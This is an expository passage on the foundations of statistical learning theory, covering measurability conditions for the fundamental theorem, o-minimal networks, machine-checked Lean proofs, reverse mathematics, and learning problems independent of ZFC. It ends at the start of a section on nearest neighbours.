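The fundamental theorem of statistical learning is false without its regularity condition, because finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that picking a rule with the lowest training error works. For one class of rules with VC dimension 1, a learner can fit every training set perfectly and still be wrong about all new data.

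### A perfect fit with a true error of 1

The classic example assumes the continuum hypothesis, which ZFC neither proves nor refutes. A set is countable if all its members can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on). The hypothesis is that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. If that is true, the numbers from 0 to 1 have an ordering in which every non-empty set has a first member and each number has only countably many numbers before it. This is not the usual ordering by size, and the proof that it exists doesn't describe it.

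The segment of y is the set of numbers that come before y in this ordering. The class consists of all the segments plus the whole interval, and each rule labels the points in its own set "yes" and all others "no". Of any two sets in the class, one contains the other. So for any two points a and b, the class can't have both a set that contains a but not b and a set that contains b but not a, and the VC dimension is 1. The learner returns the smallest segment that contains all the positive examples. If the true rule is a segment, the learner's segment lies inside it and so excludes every negative example. If the true rule is the whole interval, there are no negative examples. The training error is zero in both cases.

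Suppose the true rule is the whole interval and the examples are drawn uniformly from it. The learner returns a countable set, which has probability zero because, for any ε > 0, intervals of length ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on can cover its members with a total length of ε. The true error is therefore 1 for every sample, whatever its size. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (Pestov, 2011) traces the construction to Durst and Dudley, whose version Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth adapted to learning in 1989.

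The standard proof fails where it swaps training examples with examples from the imaginary ghost sample. For a training example x and a ghost example y, some segment is right about x and wrong about y exactly when x comes before y in the new ordering. Only countably many numbers come before any given number. So if x is fixed, a random y comes after it with probability 1, but if y is fixed, a random x comes before it with probability 0. If the event that x comes before y had a probability, both calculations would give the same answer. They differ, so the set of pairs with x before y is not measurable, which means that it has no probability and the proof's bound on that probability is meaningless.

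Pestov points out that a different learner succeeds on this class. It tries the whole interval first and turns to the segments only if some example is negative. With uniform data, the learner is right immediately if the true rule is the whole interval. If the true rule is a segment, all the examples are negative with probability 1, and any segment it returns differs from the true one only on a countable set.

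Pestov generalised this idea using Martin's Axiom, which is weaker than the continuum hypothesis and also independent of ZFC. The learner puts all the rules of a class in a suitable order and returns the first that fits the sample. It never goes past the true rule, so the rules it might return form a smaller collection, and Martin's Axiom implies uniform convergence for collections of that size. Under this axiom, every class of measurable rules with finite VC dimension is learnable from noise-free labels. So ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that an unlearnable class of this kind exists. Whether ZFC can prove that none exists seems to be open.

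Pestov also asked whether the failure of learners that merely fit the data depends on extra axioms. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues, 2026) shows that it doesn't, by constructing an example in ZFC alone. The example uses sets of probability zero in place of countable segments. Any countable union of such sets also has probability zero, but some larger unions do not, since the whole interval is the union of its single points. Let κ be the smallest number of probability-zero sets whose union does not have probability zero. The construction takes κ sets with such a union and adds them one at a time, at each stage enclosing everything so far in a Borel set of probability zero. (Borel sets are those built from intervals by taking complements and countable unions.) This is possible because each stage involves fewer than κ sets. The result is a growing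 chain whose union, Y, does not have probability zero.

The learner returns the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples, or the whole interval if a positive example lies outside Y. When the true rule is the whole interval, the true error is 1 for every sample that lies inside Y. These samples may not form a measurable event, but they have an outer probability, which is the smallest probability of any measurable event that contains them. For a suitable distribution, this outer probability is 1 at every sample size, so the learner succeeds on no measurable event of positive probability. This happens even though each rule in the class is a Borel set, so the regularity condition has to apply to the class as a whole.

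### Which classes are safe?

Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, worked through the standard proof to find out which conditions it uses. They allow noisy labels, and they call a class well-behaved if every rule is measurable and, for all large enough samples, two quantities are measurable functions of the data:

U = the supremum, over all rules in the class, of |true error − training error|

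V = the supremum, over all rules in the class, of |error on the ghost sample − training error|

The standard proofs need two quantities, U and V, to be measurable. U is the supremum (least upper bound), over all rules in the class, of the gap between a rule's error on the sample and its true error. Uniform convergence concerns the probability that U is small, so its usual definition makes sense only if U is measurable. V is the supremum of the gap between a rule's errors on two independent samples. The ghost-sample argument takes the average of V, so V must be measurable too. Krapp and Wirth proved the fundamental theorem in full for well-behaved classes, where U and V are both measurable. The direction showing that a class of infinite VC dimension can't be learned requires only that each rule be measurable.

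If a class is countable, both quantities are measurable, because the event that some rule has a gap above a given level is a countable union of measurable events. Measurability can fail only for uncountable classes, and many of these reduce to countable ones. A class is universally separable if it has a countable subclass such that every rule in the full class is the limit, input by input, of a sequence from the subclass. U and V are then the same for the subclass as for the full class.

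Ordinary networks with continuous activation functions pass this test. There are only countably many networks with rational weights, and every network with real weights is the limit of a sequence of them. A tiny change in the weights could flip the answer only for an input whose score lies exactly on the threshold between "yes" and "no". Raising the final additive constant by an amount that shrinks along the sequence keeps such inputs on the correct side.

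The reason is even simpler for a network on a real computer. Each parameter has a fixed number of bits, so the class is finite. The set of possible inputs is usually finite too. For example, a digital photograph has a fixed number of pixels, each with one of a fixed number of values. The counterexamples require a continuum of inputs and a highly irregular family of rules.

A more general guarantee comes from logic, and it also explains why the VC dimension is finite. A set is definable in a mathematical structure if a formula in the language of that structure describes it, possibly with real numbers as parameters. In an o-minimal structure on the real numbers, every definable subset of the real line is a finite union of points and intervals. The real numbers with addition, multiplication and order are o-minimal, and Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s that they remain so when the exponential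 function is added. His result covers networks built from the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Networks built from max(0, x), the most common activation function, are definable without the exponential.

To see how this limits the VC dimension, suppose the inputs are single numbers and one formula defines all the rules, with the weights as parameters. In an o-minimal structure, each rule outputs "yes" on at most k pieces, where k is the same for all values of the weights. Take 2k + 1 points in increasing order and label them yes, no, yes and so on, ending in yes. The k + 1 points labelled yes would need k + 1 separate pieces, so no rule gives this labelling, and the VC dimension is at most 2k. The rules "yes if sin(ωx) is positive", which have infinite VC dimension, output "yes" on infinitely many intervals, so no o-minimal structure on the real numbers can include the sine function on the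 whole line.

Krapp and Wirth proved that any class defined by a formula in an o-minimal structure of this kind is learnable if the distributions satisfy a completeness condition. The condition requires that, for every sample size, every subset of a probability-zero event is measurable. Even uniformly distributed numbers that all carry the same label fail it if only Borel sets count as measurable. For the very simple class of rules "yes to everything except w", neither this theorem nor universal separability applies to all distributions, so Krapp and Wirth had to prove by a long direct calculation that the class is well-behaved.

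*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) proves that a finite number of examples is enough for every definable network whose layers pass information in only one direction. It doesn't give precise sample sizes. According to the survey of earlier work in *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (2026), most network architectures in practical use are definable and learnable. But definability in an arbitrary structure is not enough. In *On Tameness, Measurability and the Independence Property*, Krapp, Vermeil and Wirth (2025) constructed a number system inside the real numbers in which a formula defines a set that isn't Borel.

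### What machine-checked proofs have added

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its axioms, so authors can't leave out a condition just because it seems obvious. An early example is a 2019 Lean proof that decision stumps are PAC learnable. A decision stump is a rule with a single threshold, such as "yes if the temperature is at most t". The proof takes a few lines on paper, but the formal version needed separate arguments about measurability.

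Many versions of the proof for rectangles assume, without saying so, that each side of the true rectangle has a strip along it with probability exactly ε/4. Such a strip may not exist. If a tenth of all patients have a recorded blood pressure of exactly 120, widening the strip to include 120 makes its probability jump by 0.1, which can take it past ε/4. The proof can avoid this assumption by using the narrowest strip with probability at least ε/4. If a training example falls anywhere in that strip, including on its inner edge, the learned rectangle reaches at least to that edge. The part of the strip that the learned rectangle can still miss excludes the edge, so it has probability at most ε/4.

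Later projects have formalised much more of the theory. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* covers bounds based on how well the rules in a class can match random coin tosses on the training examples. It handles suprema over uncountable classes by reducing separable classes to countable ones. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) instead bounds the outer probability of the bad event, which is defined even when the event is not measurable.

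The largest of these libraries, from *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026), has about 30,000 lines. People planned the proofs and an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote most of the detailed steps, over about 500 hours of supervised work. One of the main results is Dudley's theorem, which bounds the expected maximum of a family of random quantities by counting how many balls of each size are needed to cover the family. Zhang and colleagues found that textbooks typically omit some of the theorem's hypotheses. Their version requires, among other things, that certain averages exist, that each quantity is measurable and that the quantities vary continuously across the family. It also gives the constant, 12√2, which some books leave unspecified.

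The agent also worked on three target statements that were false as written. One, for example, used a rectangle to bound an integral from above when the integrand was not monotone. The agent failed to complete the proofs but kept proposing ways to restructure them. It missed the errors in several rounds of checking, and people exposed them by constructing counterexamples. Lean can't prove a false statement unless its foundation is inconsistent, but it can prove a true statement that isn't the one the author intended. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it.

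In one case, formalisation led to a better theorem. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, found that a condition like Krapp and Wirth's is stronger than the proof requires when labels are noise-free and the true rule belongs to the class. The ghost-sample argument needs a probability for the bad event that some rule does much worse on the ghost sample than on the training sample. The event has one if it differs from a Borel set only by part of a probability-zero event, so it doesn't have to be a Borel set itself.

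This weaker condition holds whenever a rule's output is a measurable function of its parameters and input together, and both lie in standard spaces such as lists of real numbers. The combinations of parameter setting, training sample and ghost sample for which the rule does much worse on the ghost sample form a Borel set, because errors are finite sums of measurable functions. The bad event is the projection of this set onto the space of sample pairs, meaning the pairs for which at least one parameter setting does much worse on the ghost sample. The projection of a Borel set may not be Borel, but it is always an analytic set, and by a classical theorem analytic sets have well-defined probabilities. The argument covers networks with either continuous or discontinuous activation functions, as well as the awkward class "yes to everything except w".

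Gupta proved that the two conditions differ. Let A be an analytic set of real numbers that isn't Borel. For each member of A, take the rule that answers "yes" only to that member, and add the rule that always answers "no". Suppose the true answer is always "no". Then with one training example x and one ghost example y, some rule is right about x and wrong about y exactly when y belongs to A and differs from x. This set of pairs isn't Borel, because if it were, fixing x outside A would show that A is Borel too. The set does have a probability, so the proof of learnability still works.

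According to its guide, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* (Gupta, 2026), the formal development contains 354 theorems in 21,728 lines. A remark in the guide claims that the two conditions are interchangeable for every class with a measurable parameterisation. Gupta's own theorem contradicts this remark, because the class built from A has such a parameterisation and meets only the weaker condition. Lean checks the formal statements, not the prose around them. A formalisation can also cover only part of a paper. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* includes one extension that was added after the formalisation, and its formal proof of the lower bound assumes one lemma without proof, except in a small case.

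A checked theorem still depends on its assumptions. Lean can confirm that a bound holds if a hospital's X-rays are i.i.d., but only someone who knows how the hospital collected them can judge whether they are. Most of the hidden assumptions that formalisation has revealed are technical conditions that practical systems meet. The i.i.d. assumption, which was always explicit, fails much more often.

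### How much of mathematics does the theory need?

Reverse mathematics, which Harvey Friedman began in the 1970s and Stephen Simpson developed, studies which axioms are needed to prove a theorem. It uses a formal language that can refer only to whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, but one such set can encode a real number, a continuous function or a sequence of either.

The base theory, RCA₀, has basic arithmetic, a limited form of induction, and an axiom that, roughly, a set exists if a program can compute it from sets already given. To find how strong an axiom a theorem needs, a logician proves the theorem from RCA₀ plus some further axiom, then proves that axiom from RCA₀ plus the theorem. The second step, called the "reversal", shows that no weaker axiom is enough. A surprising number of theorems are either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent to one of four stronger systems.

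| System | What it provides | A typical theorem at this level |
|---|---|---|
| RCA₀ | Sets that a program can compute | A continuous function that changes sign has a zero |
| WKL₀ | An infinite path through every infinite tree of yes-or-no choices | Every continuous function on [0, 1] is bounded |
| ACA₀ | Sets defined using "for all" and "there is" over whole numbers | Every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit |
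| ATR₀ | Repetition of such definitions along any countable well-ordering | Some Borel set separates any two disjoint analytic sets |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Sets defined using one "for all" over sets of whole numbers | Every closed set of real numbers is a countable set plus a closed set without isolated points |

Choosing the rule with the lowest training error is an example of a reversal. Suppose all computer programs are numbered, and rule k accepts the number n if program n stops within k steps. Each rule accepts everything that earlier rules accept, so the rules form a chain and the VC dimension is at most 1. Now suppose a learner that minimises training error receives the single example "n, yes". If program n ever stops, some rule gets the example right, so the learner must return a rule that does. If program n never stops, every rule gets it wrong. Checking the returned rule on n therefore reveals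 whether program n stops, which no program can determine in general. The same construction works relative to any given set, so the existence of such a learner for every listed class is equivalent to ACA₀. This establishes the axiomatic strength of one learning method, but not of the fundamental theorem, since another learner might avoid the search for the lowest training error.

Logicians have worked out which axioms several ingredients of learning theory need. Xiaokang Yu and Simpson studied the principle that intervals covering [0, 1] must have a total length of at least 1, even if there are infinitely many of them. RCA₀ can't prove this, because its axioms would hold even if only computable numbers existed, and a program could then cover all the numbers in [0, 1] with intervals of total length at most 1/2. It would run every program that might compute a number and place an interval of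 length 2^(−n−1) around the output of the nth as soon as that output was accurate enough. The principle is equivalent to a weakened form of WKL₀ that guarantees a path only through trees that keep at least a fixed share of the possible branches at every level.

Karl Weierstrass's theorem that polynomials can approximate every continuous function on [0, 1] is equivalent to WKL₀. The theorem implies WKL₀ because a function that stays close to a polynomial on [0, 1] is bounded, and the boundedness of all continuous functions on [0, 1] implies WKL₀. If the function comes with explicit information about how fast it can vary, RCA₀ is enough to prove the theorem. Marshall Stone's generalisation of the theorem provides one of the classic proofs that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

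The strength of the axioms behind the law of large numbers is harder to state because the law has many forms. The form that learning theory uses most, Hoeffding's inequality for counts of mistakes, needs only weak axioms. The pointwise ergodic theorem, which extends the law to many sequences of dependent observations, is equivalent to ACA₀, as Ksenija Simic showed in 2007.

No one appears to have determined which axioms the fundamental theorem of statistical learning itself needs. Part of the difficulty is stating the theorem in the language of these systems. A set of whole numbers can encode a network's weights or a countable list of rules, but not an arbitrary uncountable family of sets of real numbers, so the language can't express the well-ordering counterexample. When there are only finitely many possible inputs, the proof is finite counting, and RCA₀ should be enough for the error bounds.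 For universally separable classes on continuous data, ACA₀ would probably be enough, but this is a guess based on what the proof uses.

All five systems are far weaker than ZFC, and Lean's foundation is stronger than ZFC. In a 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Mario Carneiro proved that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. ZFC, if consistent, can't prove that even one exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. Carneiro analysed an earlier version of Lean, but the current one has nearly the same foundation.

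A Lean proof of a theorem about learning doesn't show which axioms the theorem needs. Lean can list the named axioms a proof uses, but for most results in its main library the list contains the same three, including a form of the axiom of choice. The list also leaves out Lean's built-in rules for forming types, which account for much of its strength. To show that a checked theorem can also be proved in the weaker system RCA₀, someone would have to write a new proof using only that system's axioms.

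## Can the axioms of mathematics fail to decide whether something is learnable?

ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, proves the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which determines when a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable from labelled examples. For some other learning problems, ZFC neither proves nor refutes that a learner exists.

### Estimating the maximum

A website can show each visitor one advertisement. Its owner knows who would be interested in each advertisement, but not who will visit. The owner has to use a sample of past visitors to choose an advertisement that interests the next visitor with close to the highest possible probability. In *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) studied the general form of this problem, called "estimating the maximum" (EMX).

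Let X be the set of possible visitors, F a family of subsets of X (the audiences of the advertisements) and P an unknown probability distribution on X. A learner is a function G that takes n independent draws from P and returns a member of F. The family is EMX learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size n such that for every P, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(G(sample)) ≥ sup P(h) − ε

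where the supremum is over all h in F. The learner has to choose from F, because otherwise it could always return the whole of X.

In the main example, X is the interval [0, 1] and F is the family of all its finite subsets. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues consider only distributions that put all their probability on countably many points, so that every set has a probability. For any target below 1, some finite set then has at least that probability, and the learner has to find one. To do so it must add points it has never seen, because it has to fix the sample size n before knowing anything about P, and the sample may cover little of the probability. If P is uniform on a million points, for example, a sample of 100 covers at most 0.01%.

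This is easy if X is the set of whole numbers. The learner returns every number up to the largest one in the sample. Let j be the smallest number for which 0, 1, …, j have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. The returned set has a probability below 1 − ε only if all n draws are below j, which happens with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = δ = 0.05, 59 draws are enough for any P. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) compares this to how the Allies estimated the number of German tanks in the Second World War from the serial numbers of captured ones. The same method works for any countable set, such as the fractions between 0 and 1, once its members are numbered.

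### One more point for each size of infinity

For larger sets, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues turned the problem into a game. Alice receives a finite set S of points from X, and S can be as large as you like. She sends Bob at most k of these points, and Bob has to name a finite set that contains all of S. If they can agree beforehand on a strategy that always works, that strategy is called a monotone compression scheme of size k. With whole numbers, one point is enough, since Alice can send the largest and Bob can name every whole number up to it.

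Countably infinite sets have the smallest infinite size, ℵ₀. The next sizes up are ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on, and ℵω (aleph-omega) is the smallest size above all of these. If X has size ℵ₁, its points can be ordered so that only countably many come before each point, much like the ordering behind the learner with a perfect fit and a true error of 1. Alice and Bob fix such an ordering and, for each point x, a numbered list of the points before x. Alice sends Bob the last point x of S in the ordering. All other points of S are on x's list, so she also sends the one that is furthest down that list. Bob names x and every point on its list down to and including the second point she sent, which gives a finite set that contains S.

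One point is not enough for a set of size ℵ₁. Suppose it were, and write η(y) for Bob's finite answer when he receives y. Choose a countably infinite subset Y of X. Together, the answers η(y) for y in Y contain only countably many points, so some point x of X is in none of them, nor in Bob's answer to an empty message. When Alice receives the pair {x, y}, she can't send y or an empty message, because Bob's answer wouldn't contain x. She must send x, so η(x) contains y. Therefore η(x) contains every y in Y, which is impossible because η(x) is finite and Y is infinite.

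Both arguments extend to each larger size. With ℵ₂ points, the last point of S has at most ℵ₁ points before it, so Alice sends it and then uses the two-point strategy for the rest. In general, k + 1 points are enough exactly when X has size at most ℵₖ, and no fixed number is enough when X has size ℵω or more. In *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Hart (2019) pointed out that Kazimierz Kuratowski had proved a closely related theorem about infinite sets in 1951.

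A compression scheme of size d gives a learner. The learner finds Bob's answer to every group of at most d sample points and returns the union of these answers, which is finite. If we draw n + 1 points and set one aside at random, the other n are the learner's sample. Given all n + 1 points, Alice would send at most d of them, and Bob's answer would contain all n + 1. If the point set aside is not one she would send, the learner's output includes Bob's answer and therefore contains that point. The learner therefore misses a probability of at most d/(n + 1) on average. If the continuum hypothesis is true, [0, 1] has size ℵ₁, so d = 2 and, by Markov's inequality, 799 draws are enough for ε = δ = 0.05.

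Conversely, suppose some learner, given m draws, has at least a 2/3 chance of finding a finite set of probability at least 2/3. Let S be any set of more than 3m/2 points. If the learner's output on m draws from S never contained a point of S outside the sample, it would cover at most m points of S, less than 2/3 of them, and the learner would always fail when P is uniform on S. So some point of S appears in an output based only on other points of S. Alice can leave that point out, and Bob can recover it by running the learner on every possible sample from the points she sends. If one point can be dropped in this way from every set of some fixed size, then X is smaller than ℵω.

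The finite subsets of [0, 1] are therefore EMX learnable exactly when the continuum, the size of the set of real numbers, is smaller than ℵω. Kurt Gödel showed that ZFC, if consistent, can't refute the continuum hypothesis, which states that the continuum is ℵ₁. Paul Cohen's method of forcing shows that ZFC can't rule out a continuum larger than ℵω either. So ZFC can neither prove nor refute that this family is learnable. Some news coverage confused this independence with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but Hart's earlier blog post, also called *Machine Learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (January 2019), points out that the proof doesn't use that theorem.

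### Why no dimension can settle the question

To show that a class has VC dimension at least 2, it is enough to find two points and four rules in the class that label them in all four ways. The other standard dimensions in learning theory work similarly. A dimension D has finite character if, for every number s, the claim "D is at least s" is equivalent in ZFC to a formula in which "for all" and "there is" refer only to points of the domain and members of the class. The VC dimension does not determine EMX learnability, because the class of finite subsets of any infinite set has infinite VC dimension whether or not it is learnable.

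Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues proved that no dimension of finite character can characterise EMX learnability. They compared two models of ZFC, mathematical universes where all the axioms hold. Both contain the same real numbers and the same finite sets of them, so any dimension of finite character has the same value in both. But the larger model has additional functions, including one that matches the real numbers with a set of size ℵ₁. The finite sets are learnable in the larger model but not in the smaller one, where the continuum is above ℵω.

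Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, objects that this argument requires accepting a disputed philosophical position. If the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or false, one of the two models misrepresents the real numbers, and the difference between them may not matter.

Comparing two domains within a single model of set theory avoids the dispute. ZFC proves that the finite subsets of the whole numbers are EMX learnable and that the finite subsets of a set of size ℵω are not. But any pattern formed by finitely many points and finite sets in one domain also occurs in the other, so a dimension that depends only on such patterns has the same value for both. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem from logic extends this argument to every dimension of finite character.

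### Does the learner have to be measurable?

Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues count any function as a learner, even one that nobody can describe. Hart proved that no EMX learner for the finite subsets of [0, 1] can be Borel measurable. *On a result of K. P. Hart about non-existence of measurable solutions* (Pestov, 2023) extends this to Lebesgue measurable learners. This class is larger because the Lebesgue measurable sets include every set that differs from a Borel set only by a set of length zero.

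Alice's strategy can't be measurable, even when she receives only two numbers x < y and sends one. The possible pairs form the triangle above the diagonal of the unit square, and this triangle has area 1/2. When Alice sends x, Bob's finite answer has to contain y, so she can send a given x for only finitely many values of y. The region where she sends x therefore meets every vertical line in finitely many points, and its area, if it has one, is zero. Similarly, the region where she sends y meets every horizontal line in finitely many points, so its area would also be zero. But the two regions together fill the triangle, so they can't both have areas, as they would if the strategy were measurable. The same argument works for larger sets in higher dimensions. Since a measurable learner would give Alice a measurable strategy, the learner can't be measurable either.

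Hart concluded that "EMX learning is impossible" on the interval. If the definition requires learners to be measurable, ZFC decides the question, because it proves that no such learner exists. Pestov gives a similar problem that has a measurable solution. In it, the learner may return any closed and bounded set in Euclidean space, not just a finite one, so it can return the smallest ball around the origin that contains the sample. For every distribution, the chance that the ball misses more than ε of the probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, as it was for whole numbers.

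Taylor finds the independence result less disheartening than it first appears. The proof uses only the size of the set [0, 1], not the distances between its numbers or their usual order, so Taylor thinks it is really about infinite orderings. The strategies for uncountable sets rely repeatedly on the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain functions exist without giving a way to compute them. Taylor suggests requiring the learner to be an algorithm, or restricting the domain to numbers that a program can compute to any accuracy. Only countably many such numbers exist, so Alice needs to send only one point. But no program can list exactly these numbers, so the resulting learner still isn't an algorithm.

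The independence theorem and the theorem about dimensions both remain correct under the definition they use, but the replies show that the independence depends on allowing non-measurable learners. Ordinary PAC learning avoids this independence even when any function counts as a learner, provided that the distributions are discrete, because ZFC proves that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

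### Learning from positive examples only

Hospital records list patients who have a disease, but rarely list people confirmed not to have it. A positive-only learner sees i.i.d. examples whose true answer is "yes", but its error also counts mistakes on inputs whose true answer is "no". A proper learner must return a rule from the given class. Without this restriction, the theory is a textbook exercise, because the learner can answer "yes" exactly when every rule consistent with the sample does.

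*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2026) determines which classes have a proper learner that may use random numbers, and shows that some of these classes have no deterministic proper learner. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, November 2026) proves that ZFC can't always settle whether a class has a deterministic proper learner.

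Their example is the "marker class". Take an infinite set A and a separate list of points b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, called markers. For each point, the class has a rule that accepts only that point. For each j, it also has a rule hⱼ that accepts all of A and one marker, bⱼ. The VC dimension is 2. A point of A and a marker can receive all four labellings, but no three points can receive all eight, because a rule that accepts two points accepts all of A and only one marker.

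Suppose the examples are many different points of A. A rule that accepts a single point would miss nearly all the positive inputs, so the learner must choose some hⱼ. The sample doesn't show which marker is right, and half of all inputs may be one particular wrong marker. A randomised learner can choose j at random from 1 to 1,000. Each wrong marker has at most one chance in 1,000 of being included, so wrong markers add at most 0.1% to the expected error. If a marker appears in the sample along with other points, it identifies the rule. If nearly all the examples are the same point, the learner returns the rule for that point. ZFC can prove that this kind of learner succeeds.

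A deterministic learner can only get its randomness from the sample. If A is no larger than the continuum, each of its points can be matched with a different real number. The learner goes through a fixed list of fractions until it finds one with at least n^(2/3)/2 sample points on each side. It then counts the sample points below that fraction and combines the count with the fraction's position in the list to get j. Each j corresponds to one fraction and one count, and the chance of getting that count is at most 2/n^(1/3). With a million examples, no wrong marker has more than a 2% chance of being chosen.

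This method fails when A is large enough. For any sample size n and deterministic proper learner, we can give each set of n points from A the colour j if the learner returns hⱼ, and 0 if it returns a rule for a single point. There are only countably many colours, so by a theorem that Paul Erdős and Richard Rado published in 1956, a large enough A has an infinite subset F in which every set of n points has the same colour. We then draw the positive examples uniformly from a large finite part of F, so that repeats are unlikely. If the colour is 0, the learner misses nearly all the positive inputs. If it is j, the learner always returns hⱼ, which has an error of at least one half when the true rule is hⱼ₊₁ and half of all inputs are the marker bⱼ. For every n, the learner fails in one of these ways with probability at least 3/4. OpenAI's GPT-6-Pro suggested using the Erdős–Rado theorem for this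 part of the proof.

A does have to be very large. The real numbers have the same size as the set of infinite sequences of zeros and ones. We can colour each pair of sequences by the first position where they differ. Among any three sequences, the three pairs can't all have the same colour, because at any given position at least two of the sequences must agree. The argument works at every sample size if A has size ℶω (beth-omega), the smallest size larger than those of the whole numbers, the set of their subsets, the set of subsets of that set, and so on.

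Now let A have size ℵω. In models of ZFC that satisfy the generalised continuum hypothesis, under which the power set of any infinite set has the next larger size, ℵω equals ℶω and no deterministic learner exists. In some other models the continuum is larger than ℵω, so each point of A can be assigned a different real number, and the learner based on fractions works by using these numbers to tell the points apart. A large continuum therefore makes this class learnable, although it makes the finite subsets of [0, 1] unlearnable.

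Hart's objection is weaker here. The impossibility proof uses only distributions on finitely many points, so it doesn't depend on measurability. If A is the interval [0, 1] itself, the learner based on fractions is an explicit procedure, and ZFC proves that it works whatever the size of the continuum. The independence affects only domains that nobody uses for data. It also requires that the learner not see the order of its examples, which a program reading them in sequence could use as a source of random bits.

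Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra also determined which domains are free of this problem. On any domain smaller than ℵω, ZFC proves that a class has a deterministic proper learner exactly when it meets three conditions:

- The VC dimension is finite.
- For every sample, there is a list of consistent rules, of bounded length, in which each point that the sample doesn't force to be positive appears rarely.
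- For every point that some rule accepts, the set of points accepted by all the rules that accept it is itself a rule in the class.

The proof that these conditions are enough relies on Alice's strategy for sets smaller than ℵω. On every domain of size ℶω or more, some class of VC dimension 2 meets all three conditions but has no deterministic learner. ℵω and ℶω are equal under the generalised continuum hypothesis, but ZFC alone allows ℶω to be larger. As with EMX, no dimension of finite character characterises learnability across all domains.

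Researchers have found three other learning problems that ZFC doesn't decide. Benjamin Fish and Lev Reyzin found one in 2020, in estimating the share of each class in unlabelled data. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang found another in 2023, in bandit learning, where the learner looks for the best action by trying actions and observing rewards. Julian Asilis and colleagues found the third in 2025, in proper learning with more than two possible labels. Each proof relates its problem to EMX.

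### From undecidability to independence

Sterkenburg also proved independence, but without using uncountable sets. In this setting, the inputs are whole numbers, each rule is computable, and a program lists the rules in a class. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a property of what programs compute unless all programs have it or none do. So if some of these classes are learnable and others are not, no algorithm can tell from a program whether the class it lists is learnable.

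Suppose that ZFC could settle every case. An algorithm could then search through all possible proofs until it found a proof that the class is learnable or a proof that it is not. This would decide learnability, which is impossible, so ZFC must leave some cases open. It must leave infinitely many open, because an algorithm could store the answers to finitely many exceptions and search for proofs of the rest. The argument assumes that ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers, and that learnability can be expressed as a statement about whole numbers, as PAC learnability can through the VC dimension.

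Matthias Caro had already constructed a specific class of this kind in 2021. Such a class can arise from a program that lists the same rule repeatedly while searching for a contradiction in ZFC. If it finds one, it starts listing every rule that accepts only finitely many numbers. The class of all the rules it lists has VC dimension 0 if ZFC is consistent and infinite VC dimension if it is not. ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the class is learnable, though anyone who trusts ZFC should believe that it is.

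This differs from the continuum hypothesis. Sterkenburg notes that most scholars of the foundations of mathematics would say a statement about whole numbers has a definite answer even if the axioms don't settle it, while there is much less agreement about the size of the continuum. The fundamental theorem also still holds for these classes. ZFC proves that each is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but for some of them it can neither prove nor disprove that the dimension is finite.

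### Finite and countable domains

The set of all finite texts is countable. On a countable domain, ZFC proves that the finite subsets are EMX learnable and that the three conditions characterise deterministic positive-only learning. Cohen's forcing can change the size of the continuum but not the truth of any statement about whole numbers alone, so the continuum hypothesis doesn't affect whether a class listed by a program is PAC learnable. Independence of the kind Sterkenburg describes can still occur, since it requires only an infinite list of rules on whole numbers.

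Even then, knowing that a learner exists may be of little use. Suppose someone numbers all texts in order of length, using an alphabet of 100 characters, and draws 59 of them, the longest of which has 1,000 characters. The EMX learner would return a set of up to about 10^2,000 texts. Its guarantee would hold, but nobody could use that set to predict what people will write. For positive-only learning on a countable domain, the proved bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/(εδ)³. For ε = δ = 0.05, that factor is 64 million, which must still be multiplied by a constant that depends on the VC dimension.

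A fixed neural network design on a real computer can express only finitely many rules, so neither kind of independence can affect whether it is PAC learnable.

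## Does more data lead to the best rule, and what if the data change?

PAC learning compares a learner with the best rule in a fixed class, and that rule may be poor. A hospital that doubles its archive of X-rays hopes its model will get closer to the best rule of any kind, not just the best one in a fixed class.

The best rule, the Bayes classifier, gives each input its most probable label. Its true error, called the Bayes error, is the lowest any rule can have. In an example from *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), half of the inputs have a label other than their most probable one 20% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so the Bayes error is 15%. A learner is universally consistent if, for every distribution of i.i.d. examples, its true error approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples n grows. The class of all rules on an infinite domain has infinite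 VC dimension, so no algorithm can PAC learn it. Universal consistency is still possible because the number of examples needed can depend on the distribution.

### Nearest neighbours

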